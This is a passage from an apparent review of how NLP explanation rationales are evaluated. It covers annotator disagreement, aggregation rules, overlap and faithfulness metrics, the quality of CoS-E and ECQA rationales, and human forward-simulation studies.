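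Jiang and colleagues found such differences between rationales for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs (13%). The figure was much higher with *LiTEx* (2025), a scheme that sorts written rationales into eight types of reasoning. Of 1,002 e-SNLI sentence pairs, each with three written rationales for the same label, 613 (61%) had rationales of more than one type.

Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that differed greatly, while *LiTEx* counts any difference in type. *LiTEx* classifies "Tall and short are not the same" under word meaning and "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" under logical conflict. Most readers would probably call those the same reason, so the 61% in *LiTEx* is likely too high as an estimate of real differences in reasoning. The 13% from Jiang and colleagues isn't representative either, because they mostly chose pairs that earlier annotators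 had disagreed about.

Highlights can hide differences in annotators' reasoning. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators both mark "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One means that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other means that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A machine that highlighted the same words would get a perfect score against either annotator, whatever its own reason. Annotators can also mark different words but write essentially the same explanation, in which case a machine that matched one of them would score lower against the other.

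Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight types of reasoning to Jiang and colleagues' data and to VariErr, another set of sentence pairs with labels and explanations from the same people, focusing on four annotators in each. When all four chose the same label, their agreement on the type of reasoning averaged 0.62 in Jiang and colleagues' data and 0.76 in VariErr, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they chose three different labels between them, it still averaged 0.54 and 0.50. These figures don't correct for chance, but they suggest that a shared label is only weak evidence of a shared reason.

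Individual annotators also differed in how often they used background knowledge. One of the four in Jiang and colleagues' data relied on social norms, typical causes and similar knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. A dataset that takes most of its rationales from a few prolific workers will reflect their habits, and balancing the workers by age or ethnicity won't necessarily prevent that.

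### From several annotators to one standard

In hate speech, Muscato and colleagues compared disagreement in HateXplain with disagreement in HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts labelled as offensive or not. They report Krippendorff's alpha and the mean intersection over union (IoU) between annotators' highlights. (They print the Brazilian dataset's name beside both IoU figures, but the order of their other results suggests that the lower one belongs to HateXplain.)

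| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Alpha for rationales | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mean IoU between annotators' rationales | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The datasets differ in language, topic, number of labels and annotators' expertise, so the comparison can't show why the Brazilian annotators agreed more. In HateXplain, annotators agreed on the rationale words at least as much as on the labels, so researchers who accept the labels as a standard can't reject the rationales for disagreement alone.

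A mean IoU of 0.35 between two people implies a mean token F1 of no more than about 0.52. A machine that scored 0.52 against a single annotator in HateXplain would therefore be doing about as well as another annotator. For that reason, researchers usually aggregate highlights from several annotators instead of using one person's as the standard, but they then have to choose a rule for combining them.

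One HateXplain post that Muscato and colleagues discuss shows how much the aggregation rule can matter. The post insults people who support immigration. Annotators 1 and 3 labelled it hate speech, and annotator 2 labelled it offensive.

| Words | Marked by | Majority vote | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | all three | included | included |
| illegal | annotators 1 and 3 | included | included |
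| liberal | annotators 1 and 2 | included | included |
| culture, refugees, idiot | annotator 2 only | left out | included |

Muscato and colleagues compare the rationales of two models. Model A, trained on majority votes, highlights exactly the six words that a majority of annotators marked. Model B, trained on averaged annotations, highlights all nine words that at least one annotator marked. Against the majority vote, model B has a recall of 1 but a precision of 6/9, because it highlights three extra words. Against the union, model A has a precision of 1 but a recall of 6/9, because it misses three words. The F1 is 0.8 in both cases.

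| Standard | F1 of model A (six words) | F1 of model B (nine words) |
|---|---|---|
| Words that all three marked | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Union | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average score against each annotator | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Average score against annotators who chose the model's label | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Muscato and colleagues take model B's longer list as a sign that the model better captures the diversity of human rationales. Judged against the majority vote, the same list contains three errors. The models and annotators are the same in every row of the table.

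The last row is close to a tie because the models were justifying different answers. Model A predicted hate speech and model B predicted offensive. The three disputed words came from the only annotator who agreed with model B. Majority vote and union both combine reasons that people gave for different labels, so a model can lose marks for omitting evidence for a label it didn't predict.

Muscato and colleagues chose this post to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how often the ranking flips across a dataset. In general, though, taking the union of annotators' highlights favours methods that highlight a lot of text, and requiring unanimity favours methods that highlight little.

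Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared the union of annotators' rationales with their intersection, which keeps only the words every annotator marked, on all of HateXplain. They gave classifiers only the words in each rationale and measured sufficiency, the loss of confidence compared with the full post. All four models lost less confidence with the union, as expected, because the union contains the intersection and so leaves the model more text.

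Kamp and colleagues also report that most models improved more when they learned from the union than from the intersection. The evidence for this is weak, because they express improvement as a ratio to the score of a model trained without rationales, and that baseline differed between the two experiments. ModernBERT, which had the largest gain, had a baseline F1 of 0.499 in the union experiment and 0.547 in the intersection experiment. Multiplying out the ratios gives final scores of about 0.61 for union and 0.62 for intersection. Their preference for union as training material may be right, but these results don't establish it.

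### Two scores from the same annotations

The choice of overlap score can matter as much as the choice of rule. Muscato and colleagues trained ten versions of their models on HateXplain, varying the training method and how they represented the annotators' labels and rationales. They scored each version with IoU F1, which requires a fixed set of highlighted words, and with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which uses only the ranking of the words. The correlation between the two scores was 0.01 across these ten versions and 0.35 across nine versions on HateBRXplain.

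Muscato and colleagues trained two models of the same kind, one on majority-vote rationales and the other on union rationales, and their scores were far apart.

| Training rationales | IoU F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.141 | 0.745 |
| Union | 0.495 | 0.239 |

A researcher would recommend training on the union if they reported only IoU F1, but on the majority vote if they reported only AUPRC. A model can rank words well and still highlight far too many or too few when a program turns the ranking into a fixed set, which may explain the first row. The two scores may also compare the model with different reference annotations, since Muscato and colleagues describe AUPRC as a comparison with the averaged annotations.

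Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.01 from ten cases has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.62 to 0.64. The models are also variants of a few designs, each trained with a single random seed. The result therefore can't show that the scores are unrelated in general. Token F1 and AUPRC correlated better in the same experiments, at 0.50 on HateXplain and 0.65 on HateBRXplain.

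This is a problem for the redundancy argument even if the annotations are perfect. The argument assumes that a program can compute how acceptable people would find a rationale. When two standard programs rank models differently, researchers need evidence of which program tracks acceptability, and the annotations can't provide it.

### Keeping every annotator's highlights

One way to preserve disagreement among annotators is to use a soft rationale, which gives each word a weight equal to the share of annotators who marked it, so a word that only one person marked still counts. In the post about immigration, "globalists" gets 1, "illegal" gets 2/3 and "idiot" gets 1/3. Words with a weight above 0 form the union, words above 1/2 form the majority vote, and words with a weight of 1 form the intersection. Researchers can then report results under several aggregation rules.

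Soft rationales also allow graded comparisons. For example, Muscato and colleagues compute a soft version of comprehensiveness by weakening each word's internal representation in proportion to its weight, rather than deleting the word as the ordinary version does. They find that models trained on softer rationales generally do better, although this varies with the model and the score.

With three annotators, however, the weights are very rough. If one person in three marks a word, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such annotators who would mark it runs from about 1% to 91%, though more annotators would narrow it. The weight of "idiot" could reflect a substantial minority view or one person's mistake.

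Averaging also loses track of which words belonged together. Suppose a review contains two negative phrases of two words each, and half the annotators mark only the first phrase while the other half mark only the second. All four words get a weight of 1/2. If one machine highlights a complete phrase and another highlights one word from each, both score the same against the soft rationale, although only the first reproduced a reason that annotators gave.

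Keeping the individual annotations solves this if the machine is scored against the closest one, as in Chiang and Lee's experiments. The first machine then gets an F1 of 1 and the second gets 0.5. But a single bad annotation can make a best-match score misleading, because a machine that highlights the first few words of every text would match any worker who did the same. Dataset builders therefore have to be more careful about whom they include as the number of annotators grows.

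No way of storing the highlights corrects for the wording of the task or the choice of annotators. A hundred people who all received the whole-phrase examples would give a precise estimate of what those examples elicit, just as a hundred people from one background would for that background. Researchers have to vary each factor to find out how much it matters, as Chiang and Lee, and Jakobsen and colleagues, did.

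A distribution over words also can't show why people chose them. If every annotator marks "sweatshirt" and "tank top", both words get a weight of 1, which looks like perfect agreement even though *LiTEx* records two different explanations. New judges who saw only the highlights would have to guess the reason too, so this limitation is a better argument for collecting written rationales than for a new study of highlighted ones.

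## Tests of whether annotated rationales are good explanations

Annotators can agree perfectly on a rationale that explains the answer badly, so several groups have tested annotated rationales directly, mostly by giving them to a model. They measured whether a classifier's prediction depends on the highlighted words, and whether a written rationale helps a model find the right answer or adds any information beyond the answer.

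### Highlights as input to a classifier

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of human rationales in six datasets. Researchers normally use these metrics to test whether machine rationales are faithful.

| Dataset | Task | Average words per text | Share of text in the rationale | Should the rationale cover all the evidence? |
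|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19% | yes |
| SST | Is a film-review sentence positive? | 19 | 35% | yes |
| Movie | Is a full film review positive? | 774 | 11% | no |
| MultiRC | Is an answer to a question about a passage true? | 322 | 23% | yes |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia passage support a claim? | 321 | 24% | no |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another? | 21 | 25% | yes |

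Annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in each SST sentence. Carton and colleagues then turned these ratings into rationales with a rule that keeps a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it, so the annotators did not choose the phrases as reasons.

They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset: logistic regression, random forests (sets of decision trees that vote), an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa (a pretrained language model). RoBERTa was the most accurate. Removing the human rationale lowered its confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. Film reviews had the second-largest drop, even though their annotators were not asked to mark all the evidence.

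The same highlights scored very differently with different models. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. One possible reason is that a weak model's confidence may be barely higher with the full text than with no text, so it can't fall much when the model is given only the rationale.

### Whose failure it is

A low score can result from a flaw in the annotation or in the model, as four of Carton and colleagues' examples illustrate. In one, the claim to check is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The first sentence of the passage identifies *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album, and the second begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The annotated rationale leaves out the album's title. When the model had only the rationale, its confidence fell by 0.995, presumably because nothing in the rationale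 connected "It" to the album.

A person looking at the highlighted passage would not have this problem, because they would still see the title in the sentence before it. Sufficiency tests a rationale without the surrounding text, but readers usually see highlights in context. A rationale can therefore fail this test and still be plausible.

In another example, a Wikipedia comment contains two insults, but the annotator marked only the first. Removing the marked insult lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, since the other remained. This is an annotation error, because the instructions were to identify every attack.

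The third example is a contradiction from e-SNLI. A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other, and the annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Most readers would accept those words as the reason, but the model's confidence fell by 0.998 when it was given only them. Carton and colleagues say this happened because the model had not learned that the two words conflict.

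In the last example, the text "makes sense . have a good one ." has the label "no attack". There is no attack to highlight, so the rationale is empty. The model predicts "no attack" even for a blank text, and its confidence drops by only 0.029, so the empty rationale gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score.

### Correcting for the model's baseline

Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing every drop in confidence with the drop from the full text to a blank one. With m(x), m(r) and m(x∖r) as before, and m(∅) for the model's confidence given a blank text, their corrected scores are equivalent to:

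- normalised sufficiency = 1 − (m(x) − m(r)) / (m(x) − m(∅))
- normalised comprehensiveness = (m(x) − m(x∖r)) / (m(x) − m(∅))

They limit both scores to between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Suppose a model is 0.95 confident with the full text, 0.85 with the rationale alone, 0.75 with the rationale removed and 0.55 with a blank text. The blank text lowers confidence by 0.40. The rationale alone lowers it by 0.10, a quarter of that, so normalised sufficiency is 0.75. Removing the rationale lowers it by 0.20, half of that, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.5. The empty rationale for the polite comment now gets a sufficiency of 0, because it does no better than a blank text.

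The correction changed some conclusions about the annotations. Before the correction, FEVER rationales for "refutes" seemed more comprehensive than those for "supports". The difference disappeared afterwards, so it came from the model's bias towards one label. Similar differences between labels remained in Movie and MultiRC.

Even the corrected scores depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the scores for the human rationales kept changing, sometimes by a lot. Carton and colleagues warn that these shifts could determine the result of a close comparison.

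A model can also lose confidence and still give the right answer. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.15 on average when it was given only the human rationales, but it was more accurate with them than with the full passages. Carton and colleagues then trained new models on the rationales alone. This raised accuracy on rationale-only texts in four of the six datasets, and in three of those the new model beat one trained and tested on the full text. By this measure, the annotators often found the right evidence, and the original model simply lacked training on fragments.

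### Redundant and irrelevant words

A rationale that included the whole text would be perfectly sufficient and fully comprehensive, so neither score shows whether a rationale contains unnecessary words. To find out, Carton and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the words in each rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and plotted how fast the two corrected scores fell. They call the plots fidelity curves.

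| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | falls fast | falls fast | every word carries evidence by itself |
| Redundant | falls slowly | falls fast | the remaining words are enough, but so are the deleted ones |
| Padded with irrelevant words | falls slowly | falls slowly | most deletions make no difference |
| Made of words that depend on each other | falls fast | falls slowly | neither part works without the other |

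Deleting words from a rationale lowers its comprehensiveness because those words go back into the rest of the text, where the model can use them again.

The rationales in the three single-text datasets (WikiAttack, SST and Movie) were mostly redundant. Those in e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly consisted of words or sentences that depend on each other, which makes sense for MultiRC because answering each of its questions requires information from two to four sentences. Carton and colleagues describe the FEVER rationales as padded, but they report that both curves fell fast, which by their own scheme means the rationales were brief. They caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the instructions.

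This difference affects what an overlap score means. Suppose an annotator marks two equally long pieces of evidence and a machine marks only one of them. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. In a film review, the machine's rationale is probably still a good reason for the label, but in MultiRC it may be only half of the evidence needed to support the label. F1 is the same in both cases, although a reader would notice the difference.

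### Rationales made without the model

Chan and colleagues compared annotated rationales on SST with rationales from Integrated Gradients, random words, and the inverse of the annotations, which gives the most weight to the words left out. Integrated Gradients is one of the gradient methods in Chiang and Lee's experiments. For each kind of rationale, they trained a sentiment model to depend on those rationales and then measured how much it did. Sufficiency here is again the plain loss of confidence, so lower is better.

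| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 |
| Annotated | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 |
| Inverse of annotated | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 |
| Random | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 |

It would be surprising if the annotated rationales had been the most faithful. Integrated Gradients calculates each word's importance from the model's own inputs, parameters and outputs, whereas people rated the phrases in SST before the model existed. Their annotations also stay the same for every model trained on the dataset, but models differ in which words they rely on, so one fixed set of words can't be the most faithful explanation for all of them.

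The gap in sufficiency is clearer than the gap in comprehensiveness, where the spreads overlap. The training also matters a great deal, since without it Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness of only 0.119 and a sufficiency of 0.258. Chan and colleagues also used Carton and colleagues' version of SST, in which a rule chose the words, so the result is weak evidence about rationales that people highlight on purpose. In a user study in the same paper, people still rated the rule-chosen rationales about as highly as the best machine rationales.

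### Written rationales that explain nothing

CoS-E has written rationales for its commonsense questions as well as the highlights discussed in earlier sections. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied the written rationales in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. One of the researchers sorted all 1,221 rationales in the development set by whether they gave background knowledge that helps explain the answer, and whether they leaked the answer. A rationale leaks the answer if someone could pick the right option from it without seeing the question.

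| | Leaks the answer | Doesn't leak the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives background knowledge | 82 (7%) | 59 (5%) |
| Gives no background knowledge | 547 (45%) | 533 (44%) |

Three co-authors independently sorted 100 of the items, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.65 for background knowledge and 0.84 for leaks. What counts as "background knowledge" is partly a matter of judgement, but the overall finding that 88% of the rationales added nothing to the question and answer is probably right.

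One good rationale, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", explains why a basketball with a hole would not be full of air. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the annotator wrote "discount shop retail shop", which names the answer without giving a reason. Another annotator wrote only "This word is most relevant". The sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys." appears as the rationale for 119 questions, almost 10% of the set, but makes sense for only one of them. Sun and colleagues suspect that it was a default placeholder.

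ECQA is a later dataset with new rationales for the same questions as CoS-E. Its annotators explained why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong. Their rationales average about 64 tokens, compared with 9 in CoS-E. Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to assess the rationales from both datasets.

| | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gives background knowledge (120 questions) | 30% | 86% |
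| Leaks the answer (120 questions) | 43% | 83% |
| Workers could pick the answer without the question (100 questions) | 43% | 78% |
| Workers preferred it to a bare restatement of question and answer (100 questions) | 3% | 73% |

For the last row, the researchers wrote their own rationales that just turned the question and answer into a statement. For CoS-E, workers rejected both versions 92% of the time.

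ECQA is much better but still has flaws. To explain why adults use glue sticks in an office, one annotator wrote "Adults don't go to classroom and school, and other options don't have adults", which is false. The rationales also always discuss the right option first. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 5% of the ECQA rationales in their original order, and it answered 94% of test questions correctly when given the rationales. When they shuffled the sentences in the test rationales, its accuracy fell to 77%, so it had partly learned to pick whichever option came first.

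### Helping a model find the answer

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, propose judging a written rationale by how much it helps a model do the task. Their Treu score adds two changes in accuracy, both measured against a baseline model that never sees rationales. The first is for a model given rationales in both training and testing, and the second is for a model given them only in testing. The table shows their results for T5, a text-to-text language model. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the baseline's errors that disappeared when T5 had rationales in both training and testing.

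| Dataset | No rationales | Rationales in testing only | Rationales in training and testing | Treu score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 97% |
| CoS-E, five options | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 50% |
| CoS-E, three options | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | 80% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | 58% |

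The ranking was the same with BART, another language model. Yao and colleagues conclude that even the CoS-E rationales, which people had criticised as noisy, help models.

The ranking depends partly on how easy each task was without rationales. T5 got 91% of e-SNLI right without them, so rationales could add at most nine points. e-SNLI moves from fourth place to second if the tasks are ranked by the share of errors removed.

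A more serious problem is that a rationale can help a model just by giving away the answer. Sun and colleagues' results make this very clear. They trained T5 with 5% of the CoS-E rationales and tested it on each of their four categories. It got 89% of the questions right when the rationale leaked the answer and explained nothing, but only 60% when the rationale gave background knowledge without leaking. By this standard "discount shop retail shop" is a better rationale than the sentence about air and holes. (The 60% comes from only 59 questions.)

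Sun and colleagues point out that leaking is not necessarily a fault for human readers, since explanations naturally mention the answer. The only problem is that a model's accuracy can't distinguish an explanation that also mentions the answer from one that only mentions it.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a score to make that separation. They first turn the question and answer into an empty rationale b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train one model to predict the answer y from b alone, and another to predict it from b together with the real rationale r:

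REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

The score is positive if the real rationale makes the answer more likely than the restatement does, and near zero if it adds nothing. The annotated rationales averaged 0.79 in ECQA, 0.24 in CoS-E and 0.08 in e-SNLI, where many follow a template such as "A implies B". When a T5 model wrote its own rationales for the correct answers in CoS-E, they averaged 0.41, well above the annotations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV needs good annotated rationales, because its models learn from them.

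Whether rationales help a model also depends on the task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used rationales from GPT-3.5 to train a language model to write a rationale before each answer. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy fell on 11 of 18 tasks but rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks. The study doesn't test annotated rationales, because GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales and the model had to produce them instead of reading them. But the results suggest that when a rationale fails to help, the task can be as much the reason as the rationale's quality.

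### What annotators were asked to provide

Annotators could fairly object that they were not asked to help a classifier. Zaidan and colleagues, for example, did not ask their annotators to predict which words a neural network would use, or to choose phrases that would still support the label if the rest of the review were removed.

This objection holds for the tests of faithfulness. The dispute over human studies is about plausibility, so a low sufficiency score is not a reason to stop using annotations as the standard.

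The objection also mostly holds against the tests of usefulness. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not judge a rationale with a higher Treu score to be better. They also recommend that annotators avoid counterexamples, because they suspect that models handle negation poorly. People often explain things by counterexample, so annotators who followed this advice might write rationales that are more useful to a model but less useful to a reader.

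Most annotated rationales in CoS-E do not give acceptable reasons for the right answer, so the objection that new judges are redundant fails for most of the dataset. Annotators were supposed to explain the answer, but the rationale for a question about where a teacher gives a test is a sentence about rivers. For the same question, a T5 model generated "a classroom is a learning place", which is a weak explanation but a relevant one. It would score zero on a measure based on shared words because it has none in common with the annotated rationale.

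ECQA is a more reasonable standard, but scoring machine rationales by their similarity to it also rewards a particular format. A machine rationale that gave a clear reason for the right option and ignored the other four would match only part of the annotation, even if readers needed nothing more.

Checking a dataset takes much less work than judging every method that uses it. One person sorted the whole CoS-E development set, and a program that counted repeated sentences would have found the 119 copies automatically. But cleaning a dataset may leave few rationales to use. Keeping only the CoS-E rationales with background knowledge would leave 141 of the 1,221. With so few, the margin of error on a percentage can be as large as eight points in either direction, which is too wide to separate methods that differ by only a few points.

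## Highlighted rationales scored both ways: overlap with annotations and human judgement

If a new human study is redundant, its ratings should put rationales in the same order as their overlap with the annotations does. A researcher who picks the method with the higher overlap should then get the one people would have picked. The scores can differ, since a rating out of 5 and an F1 are on different scales.

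Five studies from 2018 to 2026 are relevant here, although only some measured both overlap with annotations and human judgement. Their models are all far smaller than current chat models. Even the 2026 study used BERT, a language model from 2018, to keep its results comparable with earlier work.

### Fifty sentences and five judges

In 2022, Chan and colleagues compared annotation overlap scores with human judgements, using classifiers built on BigBird, a pretrained language model from 2020. They took 50 random sentences from the SST film reviews and showed five judges each sentence with highlights from four machine methods, with the annotated rationale, or with no highlights. Every rationale for a sentence had as many words as the annotated one, so no method could do better just by highlighting more.

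In the forward simulation, judges guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a separate study, they saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it. No model produced the annotated rationales, so the researchers counted the target label as the right guess for them, as they did for sentences without highlights.

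The four methods all learned partly from annotated rationales:

- DLM-FP uses one language model to classify the sentence and another to choose the words. Chan and colleagues designed it to be both faithful and similar to the annotations.
- AA-FP, also theirs, takes its highlights from Integrated Gradients and trains the classifier to improve them.
- SGT+P is an earlier method that also relies on Integrated Gradients.
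- A2R+P has one component that selects words and another that classifies the sentence from those words alone.

| Rationale | AUPRC | Token F1 | Correct guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Annotated | 1 | 1 | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| DLM-FP | 0.858 | 0.728 | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 0.856 | 0.710 | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| SGT+P | 0.504 | 0.510 | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
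| AA-FP | 0.476 | 0.502 | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |

The overlap scores for the machine methods cover all 1,821 test sentences, so they may differ slightly for the 50 that the judges saw.

DLM-FP, SGT+P and AA-FP come in that order on every measure. A2R+P is a close second on overlap but last on both correct guesses and ratings. There are six ways to pair the four methods, and overlap and the judges agree on which is better in four of them. Both also choose DLM-FP as the best, so a researcher who only wanted a winner would have got the same answer from the annotations. (With 50 sentences, gaps of a few points could be noise.)

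The two measures agree much more on the order of the methods than on the gaps between them. Random word weights have an AUPRC of 0.449 on SST, so SGT+P is barely better than random by that measure. But judges correctly guessed its predictions almost as often as they guessed the target label from the annotated rationales, and they rated its highlights only 0.36 points lower. A researcher who relied on overlap would probably have discarded SGT+P. However, the judges didn't see random highlights, so it's unclear how highly they would have rated those.

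Overlap was a better guide to the judges' confidence than to their accuracy. Among the machine methods, the judges were most confident with A2R+P and DLM-FP, whose highlights overlapped most with the human annotations. But with A2R+P, they guessed wrong 59% of the time.

### Rationales for a label the model didn't predict

Chan and colleagues attribute A2R+P's poor results to a mismatch between target and predicted labels. Its highlights resembled the annotations, which justify the target label, but the model often predicted the other label.

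One example is the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". DLM-FP highlighted "bad" and "ridiculous" and predicted "negative", and the judges gave it an average of 4.8. A2R+P highlighted similar words but predicted "positive", and all five judges gave it a 1. An overlap score would be about the same for both, because it doesn't depend on the prediction.

The mismatch can't fully explain the 41.2%. Without highlights, judges identified the target label 92% of the time. If they read A2R+P's sentences equally well and guessed accordingly, the model must have predicted the wrong label for about 30 of the 50 sentences. Its 19% error rate on the whole test set would mean only about nine errors. That difference is much too large to be chance, and Chan and colleagues don't account for it.

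A2R+P predicted "positive" for all six printed examples, although three are clearly negative. If the version in the user study called almost everything positive, it would have been wrong about half the time. Six examples can't establish this, particularly as the researchers selected them by their ratings. A2R+P therefore shows how overlap scores can mislead, but it probably exaggerates how misleading they would be on SST for a model that works normally.

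The mismatch could matter much more on harder tasks. On the commonsense questions in CoS-E, A2R+P was right only 20.9% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among five options. Its rationales had an AUPRC of 0.736, close to the best score of 0.764, even though about four out of five of them accompanied a wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues also recognised this problem in training, where the model's predictions change as it learns. They write that a method should ideally learn plausibility from continual human feedback, but they consider this too expensive. They argue that annotations for the target label are an acceptable substitute if the model learns to predict that label. The substitution is reasonable for DLM-FP, which classified 93.8% of SST sentences correctly, but not for a model that is mostly wrong.

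### Scoring only the correct predictions

The obvious fix is to calculate overlap only where the model predicted the target label, so that the annotation and the machine rationale justify the same label. The examples from Chan and colleagues suggest this would work quite well. On the three sentences with the highest average ratings, A2R+P predicted the right label and its highlights received 5.0, 4.8 and 5.0. The annotated rationales received 5.0 each time.

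This repair removes the rationales for wrong predictions, which may be the ones users need most. Papers usually report the model's accuracy too, so readers wouldn't mistake A2R+P for a good classifier of commonsense questions. But accuracy doesn't show whether its rationales would help someone understand or notice a mistake.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives an example of a useful rationale for a mistaken prediction. A reviewer praises Steve Martin as one of the funniest men alive, then complains that the film contains none of his usual humour. The classifier predicted "positive", and the explanation method highlighted words including "funniest" and "hilarious", which show why the classifier went wrong. Someone justifying the target label, "negative", would be more likely to mark "disappointment", so the machine's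 rationale would probably have little or no overlap with theirs.

When a model's prediction is wrong, a rationale can therefore score well on overlap and poorly with judges, or the reverse. If the model wrongly predicts "positive", highlighting "funniest" would lower the overlap score, though people would probably say it fits the prediction. Highlighting "bad" would raise the overlap score, but people say it doesn't fit.

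A rationale with a low rating can still be useful. A reader who sees "bad" and "ridiculous" highlighted next to the label "positive" would suspect an error. Strout and colleagues looked at a small number of reviews that both of their models misclassified. The model trained on human rationales tended to highlight support for its wrong answer, while the other more often highlighted support for the right one. They ask whether an explanation should offer the best support for the model's decision or bring the decision into question. Judges can't settle this by rating how well a rationale fits the prediction, because that question assumes the first aim.

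Another fix is to collect annotations for more than one label. Annotators could mark the evidence for both "positive" and "negative" in every review, and a program could compare the machine's highlights with the annotations for the label it predicted. For two labels, this would at most double the work, and the annotations would remain reusable. HateXplain already has some of this information, because annotators who chose different labels each justified their own. Collecting these annotations would be harder for commonsense questions with five options, since annotators would have to defend four answers they think are wrong.

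### Why highlights did worse than no highlights

In the study by Chan and colleagues, judges identified the target label 92.0% of the time without highlights but only 81.2% with the annotated rationale. The right answer was the same in both cases, so the annotated rationale seems to have made judges less accurate.

The way the judges used the highlights must explain the 81.2%. Chan and colleagues attribute it to the discrepancy between target and predicted labels, but for annotated rationales they counted the target label as correct, and there was no model prediction to differ from it.

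The judges may have been trying to predict the model's mistakes, since the task asked what a model had predicted and presented the highlights as the model's reasons. For example, a judge who saw only "remember" highlighted in "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" could sensibly infer that the model had missed the joke and predicted "positive". This is the right way to use a machine rationale in forward simulation, but it would produce errors with annotated rationales, because the researchers counted only the target label as correct.

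The highlights themselves may also have been odd, since the words in SST were chosen by applying a rule to people's phrase ratings. Or they may have distracted judges from the rest of the sentence. The results can't show which of these explanations is right.

The machine methods have a similar problem. If judges had ignored the highlights and guessed each sentence's sentiment as accurately as they did without them, their guesses would have matched a model's predictions at a rate that depends mainly on the model's accuracy. The table below gives this rate, calculated from each model's accuracy on the full test set and assuming that the judges' errors are unrelated to the model's.

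| Method | Expected correct guesses if judges ignored the highlights | Actual correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| DLM-FP | 87% | 83.6% |
| SGT+P | 87% | 80.8% |
| AA-FP | 86% | 72.0% |
| A2R+P | 76% | 41.2% |

By this estimate, none of the four methods helped people predict the model, partly because there was little room for improvement. People can easily guess the sentiment of a short film review, and a classifier with 94% accuracy would make about three mistakes in 50 sentences. The highlights could help only in those few cases.

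Nguyen designed a forward-simulation study that avoids this problem. A neural network with one hidden layer classified film reviews as positive or negative, or newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. Nguyen sampled up to 50 texts from each of the four possible outcomes (correct and incorrect predictions of each label). Crowd workers saw the 10 or 20 words that an explanation method had ranked highest, guessed the classifier's output and rated their confidence. The instructions and test questions included mistakes by the classifier, so workers knew to guess its output even when they thought a different label was correct.

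Nguyen collected 7,200 judgements for the newsgroup posts, which implies 144 posts, given five methods, two lengths and five workers per item. The classifier made about 44 errors on the test set, so the sample may have been 100 correct predictions and all 44 errors. The classifier would then have misclassified nearly a third of the sampled posts, compared with 6% of the test set. One of the five methods highlighted random words, which is a better control than no highlights because workers still have to interpret a marked-up text.

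Nguyen compared the workers' results with two automatic scores based on deleting words, neither of which uses annotated rationales. One is the switching point, the share of words a program has to delete, starting with the most important, before the prediction changes. A good explanation has a low switching point. For the neural network on film reviews, it was 68% for random words, 20% for LIME with 500 samples and about 6% for saliency, which ranks words by their gradients.

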